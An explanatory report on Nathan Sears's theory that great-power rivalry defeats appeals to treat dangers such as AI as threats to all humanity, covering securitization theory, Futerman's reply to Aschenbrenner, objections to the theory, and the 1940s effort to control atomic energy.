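# Objections to the claim that great-power rivalry defeats efforts to treat AI as a threat to all humanity

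## The argument that great-power rivalry defeats appeals to humanity's survival

Since 1945, scientists and some political leaders have repeatedly warned that human inventions could destroy civilization, or humanity itself. The warnings began with the atomic bomb and now extend to engineered diseases, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have sometimes responded with joint restraint, as in the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, but more often they have not. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears argues that the strongest states act when they agree that a danger threatens everyone, and fail to act when each puts its own national security and its rivalry with the others first.

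Sears developed the argument in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, and counted AI among the cases in which appeals to humanity's survival had failed. He defended the dissertation in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023) and died the following March, before he could turn it into a book. Gideon Futerman, who writes on existential risk, used the argument in a 2024 essay, "Against Aschenbrenner", to oppose the idea that the United States should race China to the most advanced AI. Both claim that great-power rivalry is the main reason such appeals fail, a claim here called "the rivalry thesis".

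### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The argument's vocabulary comes from securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde laid out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. As *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarizes it, the approach starts from the premise that an issue becomes a security issue when people succeed in presenting it as a threat to survival, rather than being one objectively.

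In Futerman's toy example, country A builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year in country B. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant. But if A fired a missile that killed five people, B might attack the launch site. Securitization theory tries to explain how the missile comes to be treated as a security matter when the smoke, which kills more people, does not.

Securitization begins with a speaker, or "securitizing actor". According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), this is usually a person or group in authority, such as a minister, a government or part of the military or economic elite, whose word carries weight with the audience. The speaker declares a threat to a "referent object", a thing with "a legitimate claim to survival". This is very often the state, but it can also be a population, a country's sovereignty or a way of life. The speaker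 then argues that the danger is too urgent for ordinary politics and calls for extraordinary measures.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains that the declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it. The audience may be the public, a legislature or some other group whose consent the speaker needs. Once the audience accepts it, measures that were unthinkable become legitimate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many governments described the virus as a danger to the population, most people went along, and lockdowns followed. Many other diseases have killed people without prompting such a response.

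The theory treats the declaration as a "speech act", an utterance that does something as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* notes that Buzan and his co-authors compared it to betting, making a promise and naming a ship. If talk of security helps to create the situation it describes, then a writer who calls AI a contest between nations is helping to create that contest as well as reporting on it.

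### Macrosecuritization

Most of the Copenhagen School's early work dealt with states and similar groups, which the school called the middle level of world politics. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) recalled that the school focused on this level because political communities easily construct one another as threats, and because speakers who appeal on behalf of individuals, or of the international system as a whole, have trouble finding an audience.

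In their article, they asked whether the theory had overlooked something between the middle level and the system level. They proposed the idea of macrosecuritization, or securitization on a scale above the state, and revived an older term, "security constellation", for the way securitizations at different levels connect. In the Cold War, the standard example, each bloc presented the other as a threat to a whole way of life, and that claim organized many smaller ones.

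Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad, in *Greenland in Arctic Security*, trace one such chain from a macrosecuritization, the confrontation between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, down to what was at stake for a state, a community and single families. The confrontation brought an American air base to Thule in Greenland, which meant that Denmark no longer had full sovereignty over the island. The base also led to the forced relocation of the local Inughuit, which threatened their identity as a people and the livelihoods of hunting households.

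The Cold War also shows that a macrosecuritization can defend something narrower than humanity, such as the West, socialism or a religion, against an equally large rival. Sears was interested in the widest version, in which the referent object is the human species and all states face the danger. The difficulty over audiences is greatest in this version.

### Sears's theory

In an earlier article, *Existential security*, Sears (2020) argued that human-made threats to civilization or human survival belong in security policy, but that neither existing framework suits them. "Human security" focuses on individual people and "national security" on individual states, and applying the national frame could even make such threats worse. He proposed a third framework, with humankind as its referent object. In a commentary with the same main title, Hobson and Corry (2023) describe the article as one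 of the first systematic attempts to connect thinking about security with thinking about existential risk.

The dissertation moved from what states should do to why they so rarely do it. Its central term is macrosecuritization failure. By the definition Futerman quotes, this occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue frames it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states fail to produce a response "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". The definition therefore excludes warnings from people with no standing on the subject and warnings that offer no hope of survival.

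The great powers matter so much because, according to the dissertation's abstract, no world political body has both the authority and the capability to speak for humanity's security and to act on it. The strongest states collectively fill that gap. They are the main speakers, because their leaders can put an issue on the world's agenda, and also the main audience, because little happens until they are convinced. Haydn Belfield (2023) recounts in the tribute *Nathan Sears* that Sears identified these states by asking which ones have the material capacity to destroy humanity, and that he named the United States, Russia and China.

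Two narratives compete for the attention of these states. In humanity securitization, a technology or environmental process threatens everyone, and the remedy is shared restraint, including limits on what sovereign states may do. In national securitization, the threat is to the nation, usually from a rival state, and the remedy is strength in the form of deterrence, military power and a favorable balance of power. The same invention can appear in both narratives. In 1945, one could see the atomic bomb as a danger that required international control, or as a weapon that one's own country must have before its enemy and in greater numbers.

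Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, observes that the two narratives often intertwine, since a nation cannot survive the collapse of civilization. Sears's claim is about which narrative leaders follow when the two call for different actions.

His answer rests on three variables: the stability of the distribution of power in the international system, the power and interests of domestic securitizing actors (groups inside a country that try to persuade the state to see an issue their way), and what political leaders believe about threats. When these conditions favor the national narrative, in the abstract's phrase, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

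The attempt to bring atomic energy under international control illustrates Sears's variables, though the facts here come from later writers rather than his own analysis. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which proposed an international authority over atomic energy. Power was unevenly distributed and about to shift. According to Futerman, the Americans had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not forgo building one until they gave theirs up. Within the United States, the scientists who favored international control lost out to officials and colleagues who saw the bomb as a national asset. The leaders' beliefs also worked against international control. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work, and its author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, describes President Truman as only half persuaded of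 the danger to humanity or of the need for extraordinary measures. Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

Conditions therefore shape which narrative prevails, the narrative leads to consensus or rivalry among the great powers, and that leads to action or inaction. Sears allowed that this chain could end well. According to the abstract, when the humanity narrative prevails, it "can open space for great power consensus", meaning agreement among the strongest states that an issue threatens humanity and calls for extraordinary action.

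### The cases

Sears studied three cases in detail: the effort to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI from 2014 onward. He defended the dissertation in October 2022, so his account of AI ends just before the release of ChatGPT and the public argument about extinction that followed.

He placed these three within a wider record of ten appeals to humanity's survival. Futerman lists all ten and names four as successes or partial successes. Belfield describes the same record as a puzzle about why the great powers agreed on some threats and not on others. His list matches Futerman's, except that he leaves out the ozone hole and treats climate as one issue.

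| Appeal | Outcome in Sears's record | Who reports the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy (detailed case) | Failure, after a promising start | Belfield; Futerman |
| Nuclear proliferation | Success or partial success | Belfield; Futerman |
| Biological weapons (detailed case) | Success or partial success | Belfield; Futerman |
| Ozone hole | Success or partial success | Futerman |
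| Nuclear winter | Success or partial success | Belfield; Futerman |
| Global warming | Failure | Belfield, as "climate change" |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Belfield, as "climate change" |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | Belfield |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Belfield |
| Artificial intelligence (detailed case) | Failure | Belfield |

Nuclear weapons appear in several rows because Sears counted appeals, and people made different appeals about the same weapons. Stopping their spread to new countries requires much less of the states that already have them than abolishing them would. People also warned of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. The individual scores may still be wrong, and Belfield himself had doubts about the one for biological weapons.

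According to Futerman, both narratives were present in every failure, and the national one prevailed. The successes matter just as much to the theory, because they are the evidence that the national narrative does not have to prevail.

### The argument in five premises

The following list is this report's reconstruction of Sears's argument, based on the dissertation's abstract and Futerman's account. It applies the argument to AI.

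1. Great powers decide. No world authority can speak or act for humanity's security, so an appeal to humanity's survival succeeds only if the strongest states accept it and act on it.
2. Two narratives compete for those states' acceptance. One presents a danger to humanity that calls for shared restraint. The other presents a danger to the nation, usually from a rival, that calls for strength.
3. Rivalry favors the national narrative. An unstable distribution of power, influential domestic groups with an interest in national strength, and leaders who fear a rival more than a technology all push the same way.
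4. The victory of the national narrative blocks adequate action. States that put national security first reject the measures that would reduce the danger to everyone, and often add to the danger themselves.
5. AI fits the pattern. Powerful states already treat it as a source of national advantage, and the United States and China are rivals.

Therefore, while the rivalry lasts, appeals to treat AI as a threat to all humanity will probably not lead to a response equal to the danger.

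The "probably" is needed because premise 3 describes a tendency, which a stable balance of power, well-placed advocates of restraint or an unusually worried leader could in principle counteract. Premise 4 concerns the content of policy. Futerman contrasts the usual tools of national security, which are military force, deterrence and the balance of power, with the mutual restraint and careful assessment of risk that he thinks advanced AI requires. A government can hardly race for supremacy in a technology while joining a halt to its development.

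### From atomic energy to AI

Besides Sears, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* also provides evidence for premise 5. It examined twenty-five statements about AI from government agencies, scientific and technical organizations, and the media. Some statements named concrete adversaries and justified extraordinary measures, while others described risks and proposed preventive rules within ordinary regulation. The study also found a tension between statements that securitize AI for the nation and statements that present it as a global risk to humanity, the competition that premise 2 describes.

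The national version is easy to find among American policymakers and companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reviewed what leading AI companies told the US government about its AI Action Plan and found that they had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. OpenAI, for example, urged a plan that would strengthen national security. The paper argues that this language turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival". Competition also makes audiences easier to persuade. *High vs. Low AGI* cites American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a securitization that succeeded because people already felt threatened.

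*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that they describe AI's dangers in increasingly similar terms but act on them differently. According to the paper, the Chinese state treats AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with comprehensive regulation under state control. Governments can therefore describe the dangers in similar terms while disagreeing about what is in danger, and Sears's great-power consensus requires them to agree on that too.

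Appeals to humanity's survival continue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers need to recognize the less familiar risk that an arms race could lead humanity to lose control of AI altogether. It also quotes a call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. AI is now described both as a threat to humanity and as an object of great-power rivalry, much as atomic energy was in the 1940s.

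### Futerman's case against a national race

Futerman wrote his essay in reply to *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 tract in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before China does. Futerman reads it as a nearly pure example of national securitization, noting that "national security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six. He finds that only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to a risk AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China.

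Futerman then applies the theory's questions to Aschenbrenner's tract. The referent object is the United States, or sometimes the free world. The threatening Other is China, which might steal the technology at the decisive moment. In a humanity narrative, the threatening Other would be superintelligence itself. Futerman grants that Aschenbrenner may sincerely want to protect everyone by securing a future for liberal values. But he thinks the practical result is the same, because a universal creed with an enemy state looks much like nationalism once governments act on it, as it did in the Cold War.

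Futerman's main charge follows from the idea of the speech act. He calls Aschenbrenner's forecast of a race performative because it helps to bring the race about by persuading officials that the race is inevitable. He takes this risk seriously because experts have influenced governments before. The physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, to whom Aschenbrenner compares his circle, helped to create the atomic bomb, and Szilard later failed to get it under control.

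Most of the essay concerns premise 4, which is about what would happen if the national narrative won. Futerman expects that a secret government project would sideline the people most worried about safety, as happened to the atomic scientists. He also expects it to make a moratorium or a single international project nearly impossible, because states that had declared AI essential to their survival would not trust one another enough to share it. He cites the failure of the Baruch Plan as evidence.

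Futerman also doubts that a country could race first and slow down later. Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work. Futerman replies that security establishments are poor judges of whether they are in a race. American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed. The United States could use its lead for caution only if it stopped treating AI as a matter of national survival, the attitude that had produced the lead.

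The race could also start a war. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage even over a country with nuclear weapons. If so, Futerman argues, a nuclear-armed rival that expected this would have a motive to strike first. But he also argues from the same premise that both sides might prefer that nobody build superintelligence, even if they never agreed on how likely it was to escape human control. Neither side can be sure of winning the race, and neither has superintelligence yet, whereas in 1946 one side already had the bomb.

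Futerman does not claim to have shown that a humanity narrative would prevail, and he concedes that the national one may be easier to promote. But he thinks AI has some advantages over earlier cases. A halt to the most advanced AI development would affect far fewer people than a transition away from fossil fuels. Several leading companies have said publicly that their products could endanger humanity, which makes it harder for them to deny the danger later. He also returns to Buzan and Wæver's constellations to suggest that, since a macrosecuritization was strong enough to make regional quarrels secondary during the Cold War, a strong enough fear of AI might do the same to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

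AI could also be governed without securitization. Societies govern most technologies through ordinary politics, in which experts, regulators and competing interests weigh benefits against drawbacks. Futerman places much of the existing AI safety work in that category, including technical standards, tests of dangerous capabilities and legal duties for developers. He worries that national securitization would displace these measures too, because a government convinced that its survival depends on speed would treat them as a distraction.

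## Whether a failed appeal means a failure to reduce the danger

Sears defined macrosecuritization failure partly by its result, so an appeal fails if it does not "catalyze" a sufficient response by states. The word "failure" therefore covers both a warning that governments reject and a danger that they leave in place. The rivalry thesis depends on distinguishing the two, because in that thesis the rejection explains why the danger remains.

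### Two circular arguments

Sears counts an appeal as failed only if the action that followed was inadequate. Saying that the failed appeal for international control of atomic energy led to inadequate action therefore doesn't explain why the failure matters, because it would be true by definition whatever had happened in the 1940s.

A reader raised a version of this objection in the comments under Futerman's essay. Futerman had written that if the national narrative leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. The reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman conceded that he had worded the point poorly. He explained that, by definition, a failure means only that the threat remains, and that a critic could dispute whether the victory of the national narrative causes failure. He also called the definition "quite slippery" and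 said he could think of scenarios in which an appeal fails and effective action follows anyway, though he considered this beside the point. The reader answered that such a definition would confuse any discussion of the subject.

Futerman's restatement saves the main causal claim, because whether a national view of the atomic bomb wrecked the plan for international control is a question about events, and the answer could be no. But his concession matters more than he allowed. The claim that failed appeals leave humanity in danger depends on the verb "catalyze", which can be read in two ways. If an appeal fails whenever states do too little, the claim is empty, because effective action can never follow a failed appeal. If an appeal fails whenever it does not itself move states to act, the claim is sometimes false, because states may take effective action for other reasons.

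Great-power consensus raises a similar problem, though this objection comes from the theory's wording rather than from a published critic. In Futerman's summary, consensus also requires the great powers to agree that the threat takes precedence over other concerns. Governments seldom announce such priorities, so a researcher will be tempted to infer agreement from their conduct, such as signing a treaty. The researcher cannot then use the consensus to explain the treaty without other evidence that the consensus existed.

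Biological weapons show that states can reduce a danger even if appeals to humanity don't persuade them. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, states first dismantled their biological weapons programs for reasons of national security, and only later negotiated the convention. The United States gave up its program to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. A researcher who looked only at the treaty could easily and wrongly conclude that the powers had put humanity first.

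Sears can avoid this mistake because leaders' beliefs are one of the variables in his theory, and historians can look for evidence of those beliefs in minutes, diaries and letters that predate a decision. The description of Truman's and Stalin's attitudes to international control supports the theory if it rests on what the two men said and wrote at the time, but not if it is inferred from their failure to agree.

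### How securitization theory measures success

Sears inherited part of the difficulty from the Copenhagen School. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, found several tests of success in the school's 1998 book. One passage requires emergency action that breaks free of normal rules. Under another, nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, as long as somebody argues that the threat is existential. A third leaves the decision to the audience. In Floyd's best reconstruction, an issue becomes securitized when the audience accepts the threat, and the securitization succeeds when extraordinary measures follow. Floyd keeps "success" in quotation marks because even then it does not mean that anyone has averted the threat.

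According to Floyd, Mark Salter observed in 2011 that the Copenhagen School describes securitization as legitimizing emergency measures, which leaves it unclear when securitization succeeds and therefore when it fails. His own stricter test for success required public debate, an audience that accepts both the threat and the proposed measures, and new or emergency powers for the government. Continuing an existing policy would not count.

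The gap was still there eight years later. Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, complained that scholars had studied successes almost exclusively and had given little indication of what a failure would look like. He suggested several reasons why an appeal might fail:

- The speaker may misjudge the setting. An accusation of witchcraft has a different effect in Salem today than it had in the 1690s.
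- The speaker may lack authority with the audience.
- The threatening object may be hard to treat as a threat. President Obama called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, yet he oversaw a massive upgrade of the American arsenal as a necessary security policy.
- The audience may refuse to believe the warning. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, many Liberians distrusted their government so deeply that they assumed it was lying.

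Great-power rivalry could have caused some of these failures, such as the American reluctance to give up nuclear weapons, but it has little to do with others. A defender of the rivalry thesis therefore has to show that an appeal failed because of rivalry rather than because the speaker was unconvincing or the public distrustful.

Floyd's own test has three conditions. Somebody identifies a threat that justifies a response, a relevant agent changes its behavior, and the person who identified the threat justifies the change by pointing to it. The last condition is useful here because it links the action to its stated reason. If a government restricts exports of AI chips and cites only the Chinese military, it has not acted on an appeal to humanity's survival, even if the restriction happens to make everyone safer.

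Floyd would object to the word "sufficient" in Sears's definition. She thinks practitioners, rather than scholars, should decide when something counts as successfully securitized, since the theory holds that people construct security issues. Her approach works for a theory of how issues become matters of security, but not for Sears's question, because a government can sincerely believe it has dealt with a danger and be wrong.

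### Measuring acceptance, action and danger separately

Researchers can avoid both circular arguments by recording three things separately for each appeal, each based on its own evidence: whether the strongest states accepted the humanity narrative, whether they took extraordinary action, and whether the danger fell.

Researchers can judge whether leaders accepted an appeal by what they said and wrote before they decided. To judge whether governments acted on it, researchers can use Floyd's standard, which is workable at least for liberal democracies. She counts a measure as exceptional when a government passes new laws to address the threat, gains new emergency powers, or uses its existing security apparatus on a new kind of problem. International action would need a comparable standard, such as whether states accepted inspections or gave up a whole class of weapons. To judge whether the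 danger has fallen, researchers have to rely on people who study the hazard.

These measurements give eight combinations. Two of the examples below are hypothetical, and historians might classify some of the others differently.

| Humanity narrative accepted | Extraordinary action taken | Danger reduced | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Governments agree that certain industrial chemicals are destroying the ozone layer and phase them out, and the layer begins to recover. |
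| Yes | Yes | No | States ban biological weapons for the sake of all mankind, and the Soviet Union secretly expands its program. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hypothetical: governments agree that advanced AI endangers everyone, and routine licensing and testing prove to be enough. |
| Yes | No | No | Leaders describe climate change as a catastrophe for humanity but adopt no emergency measures, and warming continues. |
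| No | Yes | Yes | The United States gives up biological weapons to keep them from its adversaries, and the risk of an attack falls for everyone. |
| No | Yes | No | The United States and the Soviet Union build large nuclear arsenals against each other. |
| No | No | Yes | Hypothetical: advanced AI proves too expensive for companies, and governments that see no special danger or advantage in it decline to pay. |
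| No | No | No | In the early years of climate politics, industry campaigns cast doubt on the science, governments do little, and emissions rise. |

Biological weapons appear twice because the American decision and the later treaty were separate events. The Soviet violation is also why Belfield doubts that the treaty should count as a success. In *Nathan Sears*, he notes that the Soviet program was the largest ever and the only one whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons.

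Sears's definition groups together every example with "No" under "Danger reduced", but the remedies differ. Better advocacy might have helped in the early years of climate politics, when the audience doubted the warning. It would have done little about the Soviet program, since the Soviet government had already signed the ban, but inspections might have helped.

The American decision on biological weapons is the most difficult example for the rivalry thesis, because a government acted for national reasons and the danger to everyone fell. Premise 4 of the argument, that there is no adequate action when the national narrative wins, describes a tendency, so it is consistent with a few such cases but not with many. Cases in which leaders accepted the humanity narrative and still did nothing would also weaken the thesis, since something other than the choice of narrative must have stopped them.

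For AI, the danger is by far the hardest thing to measure, because nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. Whether the danger has fallen also depends on the period considered. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* observes that people widely credit nuclear deterrence with making major wars rarer, though a war that did come would do far more damage. A policy like that may lower the risk this year and raise it over a century. Sears's phrase "reduce or neutralize" also leaves the standard unclear, because reducing the danger modestly is much easier than removing it.

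### Whether a successful appeal would be good

Futerman thinks a successful appeal to humanity's survival is probably safer in the long run than the alternatives. Hobson and Corry find that Sears also took a largely positive view of security as a goal, but they are much less sure themselves.

Hobson and Corry first ask who speaks for humanity. People who claimed to act for humanity or civilization have often excluded others from it, calling them "savages" and classing them with nature. Treating everyone as a single vulnerable population also hides large differences in who creates extreme risks and who is exposed to them. Hobson and Corry fear that a dominant set of interests could be passed off as humanity's.

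Sears's theory makes this worry more pressing. If the great powers speak for humanity, Washington, Moscow and Beijing decide what its survival requires. Sears raised the problem himself in a 2020 conversation that Belfield recounts. He asked who defines humanity and for what ends, and said his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference".

Another concern is that a threat to the whole species could legitimize almost any emergency power. Hobson and Corry cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as the most dramatic example so far, because in their reading it leads to pervasive surveillance of the planet and pre-emptive policing. They see a danger that a global security elite, acting within the existing hierarchy of states, would decide whether an emergency existed and what it required.

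Hobson and Corry also doubt that the idea of security can be applied to the planet in the same way as to the nation, whereas Sears had argued that its logic stays the same whatever needs protection. Wæver modeled securitization theory on how states began using the word "security" around 1940, when institutions of "national security" began to replace ministries of war. That usage divides the world into "us" and "them". If this way of thinking carries over, an effort to protect humanity could reproduce the practices of national security on a larger scale.

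These objections concern what to do about failed appeals, not whether rivalry explains the failures. Their force depends on the measures that a successful appeal would bring. A treaty in which the great powers limited their own AI projects would involve far less than policing the planet, though somebody would still have to check that they complied. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that governments would probably need to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. This monitoring would affect few people if only a handful of companies could build such a system, but it would start to resemble what Hobson and Corry fear if thousands of small groups could.

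### Risks, threats and ordinary regulation

A danger can be serious without being an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguished threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. An AI system that is escaping its developers' control would be a threat, while poor security at AI companies and training methods that nobody fully understands would be risks. Threats call for defense, and risks call for long-term precaution. Corry used "riskification" to mean presenting an issue in terms of risk, and he held that it differs from securitization and has dangers of its own.

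American documents on AI contain the language of both risk and threat. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* coded passages by theme in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Regulation accounted for about 20 percent of the coded passages in the order and 3 percent in the report. Militarization accounted for under 2 percent in the order and almost 11 percent in the report, which mentioned China 696 times. The comparison covers only two documents, but it suggests that a government can present AI as a risk and as a threat at once, depending on the institution.

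The distinction also complicates Sears's two narratives, which differ over who is in danger. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, warned of catastrophic risks to humanity but, according to the study, wanted governments to manage those risks without extraordinary measures. Sears's definition covers only appeals that offer survival through extraordinary action, so it arguably leaves out warnings made on behalf of humanity in support of careful regulation.

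Some scholars criticize the language of risk. Floyd objects that scholars who separate risk from security ignore officials' own views of their work, since an official may regard a preventive measure as security policy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* warns that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to monitor their own behavior. Hobson and Corry add that security measures could spread without limit if governments applied emergency thinking to every condition that might lead to harm.

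Ordinary regulation avoids some of these problems because it allows governments to weigh safety against other goods. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* cites the requirement in Biden's order that developers of the largest models report on their training and test results. Drug makers and aviation companies meet comparable requirements without anyone declaring an emergency. *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* argues similarly that securitization turned climate change into a matter for states pursuing their national interests, and that climate policy should return to open debate in civil society.

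If this sort of regulation can make AI much safer, the danger could fall even if the great powers reject the humanity narrative. Defenders of the rivalry thesis would then have to show that rivalry blocks ordinary regulation as well as extraordinary action. Futerman expects that it would block both. Ordinary rules are also easy to undo. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

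Regulation may also depend on some alarm about the danger. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) found that apocalyptic images of climate change rarely led to exceptional measures and instead advanced risk management. But it argued that this risk management depends on those images for its legitimacy. Regulators who want to keep AI within ordinary politics may therefore owe some of their support to people who describe it as a threat to human survival.

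The main reply to the case for regulation is that ordinary politics may be too slow. According to *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed about the danger of the atomic bomb when it was new. By the time they widely recognized the danger, so much had formed around the weapons that eliminating them was difficult. A government that waits for regulation to fail before taking stronger action on AI could face the same problem.

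In a later chapter, *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that a duty to securitize arises only after less harmful options have been tried and failed. Governments may securitize earlier, but are not obliged to, if they expect it to have the best chance of dealing with the threat and it meets her other conditions, including proportionality. She also allows that, in rare cases, the duty can arise before the alternatives are tried because the evidence against them is already sufficient. For example, a state under ballistic missile attack must try to shoot the missiles down, because it is too late for diplomacy.

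People who expect AI to escape human control within a few years think the situation is close to that of the missiles. If they are right, governments should not wait for regulation to fail. But Floyd's exception requires sufficient evidence that the alternatives will not work, and the speed of AI development alone is not sufficient. Her more permissive test is demanding too, because it requires comparing securitization with the other available options. A government that declared an emergency to race a rival would have to show that racing was more likely than regulation to avert the danger.

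## Whether rivalry determines the outcome

The case for racing a rival to advanced AI depends on the belief that joint restraint would fail. The rivalry thesis may support that belief strongly or hardly at all, depending on which of three versions one has in mind:

- The certainty version: appeals to humanity's survival always fail while the great powers are rivals.
- The tendency version: such appeals fail more often when the great powers are rivals than when they are not.
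- The conditional version: rivalry defeats an appeal if certain other circumstances are present, and the theorist has to name them in advance.

A single success between rivals refutes the certainty version, and the Cold War supplied several candidates. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and concluded the first agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites SALT as evidence that "even bitter rivals could find ways to cooperate". A defender could reply that SALT only limited arsenals, and that rivalry always defeats appeals to give up the most valuable weapons. But that reply makes the outcome depend on the weapon's value as well as on rivalry, which is the conditional version.

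Researchers can test the tendency version only by comparing many appeals, some made during rivalry and some not. They can test the conditional version on a single case by asking whether the named circumstances were present and whether the result depended on them.

### Which version Sears held

Sears's three variables support the conditional version because all of them can change. The distribution of power can settle, domestic groups can lose influence, and leaders can change their minds or die. But in the dissertation abstract, reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears states without qualification that the appeal fails once the national narrative prevails. Futerman's summary in *Against Aschenbrenner* is softer, claiming only that such appeals "tend" to fail.

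The abstract does not rank the three variables or explain how they combine, so it is unclear what the theory would predict if the balance of power were stable but leaders were very afraid of each other. A researcher who decided after the event which variable had mattered could make the theory fit any result.

In another paper, Sears came closer to claiming that rivalry makes failure certain. He proposed that astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth because civilizations learn to destroy themselves before they build the political structures that would prevent it. This would have to happen almost everywhere to explain the lack of signs. But he offered it as a hypothesis, and it concerns the absence of world government in general rather than rivalry between particular powers.

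People who apply the atomic case to AI use all three versions, often without saying which. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that international agreements "are hard, especially with dictatorships". This describes a tendency, and attributes it to the type of government as much as to rivalry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers mostly treat the failure of 1946 as a cautionary lesson, although some have revived the idea of international control.

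Writers usually start treating rivalry's victory as certain when they infer from a past failure that an approach cannot work. Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in AI development as "clearly not the way". Futerman, who disagrees with him, makes a similar inference when he takes the failure of the Baruch Plan as good evidence that national securitization "cannot be the basis for existential safety through collaboration", but one failure is too little to establish that. His claim that the national narrative itself is "far from inevitable" is easier to defend.

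### Why a constructed threat is hard to call inevitable

The claim that rivalry must defeat efforts to treat AI as a threat to all humanity fits badly with securitization theory, in which the outcome depends on what speakers say and audiences believe, either of which could have been different. A theorist who insists that the national narrative must win therefore needs something outside the theory to guarantee it, such as the distribution of power. But then the distribution of power explains the outcome, and the speeches and audiences explain very little. This objection is an inference from the theory's premises and does not come from a published critique of Sears.

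The best reply is that people can find it very hard to change something they have constructed. Money is a convention, but nobody can make a banknote worthless by deciding that it is. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* makes a similar argument about the system of sovereign states, using the atomic negotiations of the 1940s as one of its cases. It argues that the system "nudges" policymakers to "eternalize" nuclear weapons and climate change, meaning to regard them as compatible with humanity's indefinite existence. On this account, a leader who rejects a radical plan may sincerely care about humanity and believe that humanity can live with the danger. But a nudge is weaker than compulsion, so the argument supports only the claim that rivalry tends to defeat efforts to treat AI as a threat to all humanity.

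Writers on nuclear weapons have had the same disagreement. Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* describes one school that considers the deployment of large arsenals "largely natural and inevitable", given the nature of international politics, and another that considers it a huge and avoidable mistake. The best years to examine for evidence are 1945 and 1946, because large arsenals did not yet exist and governments were openly discussing an alternative.

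### The attempt to control atomic energy

Some scientists wanted negotiations before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on international control. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which examines the episode for lessons for technologies such as AI.

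In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, the retiring secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed an agreement with Moscow. The Soviets would not develop a bomb, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. His memorandum was so unclear that some people at the cabinet meeting thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

That December, Secretary of State James Byrnes went to Moscow to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets surprised him by agreeing. Their one condition was that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly, which decided by majority and leaned toward the United States.

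Byrnes then asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on American policy. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist, wrote the plan, and the committee sent it to Byrnes in March 1946 as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The board did not believe inspections alone would work, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and carry out every activity with a military use, leaving power stations and peaceful research to states. It would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The United States would transfer its bombs and facilities in stages. The board left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union.

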